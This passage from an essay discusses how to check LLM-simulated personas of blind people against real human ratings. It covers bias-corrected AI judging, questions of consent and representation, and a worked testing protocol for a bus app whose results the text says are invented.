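An AI judge can apply the same instructions to 10,000 personas, find contradictions, and count how often a habit or phrase recurs across the set. In earlier tests, some models predicted how groups would judge comments better than a single human did, and one found every omission that researchers had planted. These are good reasons to use AI judges for screening.

AI judges are a poor substitute for an independent standard of accuracy, because the judge and the simulator may have learned the same mistakes. If both learned the false idea that blind people fear touchscreens, the judge will rate a portrayal of a blind woman who is nervous about using one as accurate. Using a judge from a different company helps only if its training text described blind people differently.

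A small human sample can correct an AI judge's average. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 simulated replies and gives them 4.2 out of 5 on average. Blind women then score 50 of those replies, chosen at random. They give an average of 3.1, while the judge gave the same 50 replies 4.1. The corrected average is

$$4.2 + (3.1 - 4.1) = 3.2.$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The human scores remove the judge's bias, while the judge's scores on the other 950 replies reduce the effect of luck in choosing the 50. How much they help depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and AI scores. With the best weighting and a very large number of AI scores, $n$ human scores are worth about

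$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

human scores without the AI. At a correlation of 0.8, 50 scores would do the work of about 139. At 0.3, they would do the work of only 55.

The method assumes the human scores are a random sample of the scores the designer wants to know about, but volunteers' scores rarely are. Suppose 40 of the 50 blind raters are young and give an average score of 4, while the other ten are older and give an average of 2. The plain average is 3.6, but if half of all blind customers are older, the average should be 3.0.

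In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) extend the correction to such cases. They have a language model rate texts as if it were a person with given characteristics, then train a second model to predict human ratings from its ratings and other information. They correct these predictions with the actual human ratings, giving more weight to the kinds of raters and texts that the human sample underrepresents. The estimate is valid if either the prediction model or the weights are good enough. In tests with artificial sampling bias, this method was more reliable than using AI ratings or human ratings alone.

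This correction still assumes that the recorded characteristics explain why raters differ. If the designer records age but not how long a rater has been blind, the weights may correct for the wrong thing. The correction also estimates what blind raters would say about a persona, which is useful but does not show that the persona is accurate.

### Should the people portrayed have the final say?

Some people would object that these methods treat blind women only as a source of data, and that those affected by a portrayal should judge it regardless of the statistical results. A company that consults a simulation uses it in place of real women in a decision that affects them. Even if the simulation predicted every answer correctly, the women could not raise a problem nobody had asked about or refuse to take part.

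Hu and colleagues, who study simulations, warn that replacing people with approximations could deprive marginalised communities of chances to shape decisions about them. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, promises that real people will keep answering the center's surveys. Pew accepts elsewhere that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but it considers asking real people a core philosophical point of polling.

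The usual alternative is a panel that claims to be neutral. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) discusses the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that the ideal of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. Sighted raters who see themselves as ordinary users could do this without noticing.

But Neuman also explains that a group of raters' approval does not make a system just, because people's preferences can be misinformed or adapt to oppressive conditions. A blind woman who has never owned an accessible oven may accept a persona who expects little from an accessible oven.

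Asking blind people to check a portrayal has practical problems. They are a small group, and if every company with a persona asked them to check it, they would spend a lot of time correcting other people's products. Paying them would make this fairer, and companies could share the answers they collect, but neither would remove the burden. The people who volunteer may also be more confident with technology than those who don't. And a majority of blind women could approve a portrayal that someone who has just lost her sight finds insulting.

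These objections weaken the idea that a few insiders can certify a portrayal as accurate, but they do not defeat the claim that members of a group should have a say in whether and how others simulate them. Blind people can decide which uses are acceptable and which errors matter most, while researchers use a proper sample to measure how often the simulation makes those errors.

### A protocol for a transport app

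A bus company would have reason to be careful if it wanted to use simulated blind passengers to predict which parts of its new app will cause trouble. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026) observes that existing simulators focus on other kinds of behaviour rather than the physical difficulty and frustration disabled people experience with faulty interfaces. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, found that many studies tested with researchers, students or developers, often instead of the intended users.

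The company pays five blind passengers to help choose the tasks and mark the ones where failure could be dangerous. These five can also veto the project. Another 60 blind passengers test the app, and 20 more act as judges. The company recruits through several channels and reserves places for older people and those who lost their sight as adults. It records each person's vision, screen reader and frequency of bus travel. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) described its 15 participants similarly. Paying all 85 people would cost $5,100 at the $60 each that Park and colleagues paid.

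The 60 passengers try ten tasks, such as finding the next bus home or noticing that a stop has closed. They answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as "Would you rely on this app on a route you don't know?", and describe in their own words how one task went. The model then simulates the same 60 people, using each person's profile and the text that the screen reader reads out at each step, but none of the results. The company's staff also write down their forecasts before anyone sees the results.

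The main score is the average gap, in percentage points, between real and simulated results on the 20 items. The limit for this gap should be above zero, because even a perfect forecast for all blind passengers would differ from the results of a group of 60 by up to about 5 points on average. The company also compares how much the number of completed tasks varies among real passengers and among simulated ones. Each judge reads five real and five simulated descriptions of similar length, says which are real, and gives reasons. The company uses these 200 judgements to calculate $d'$.

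The company sets the limits in the table in advance and rejects the simulation if it breaks any of them. A simulation that passes is acceptable only for similar tasks and the same version of the model. The results here are invented.

| Score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | At most 10 points, and smaller than the staff's gap (12) | 8 points |
| Spread in tasks completed | 75–125% of the real spread | 55% |
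| Underestimate of failures on any dangerous task | At most 20 points | 26 points |
| Judges' sensitivity ($d'$) | Not clearly above zero for reasons to do with travel or the app | 0.1 |

The simulation fails on two counts, although its averages are close and judges could not tell its descriptions from real ones. The dangerous task was noticing a closed stop, and 40% of the real passengers missed it, compared with only 14% of the simulated ones. The company can now use what the 60 passengers said about the closed-stop alert to fix it.
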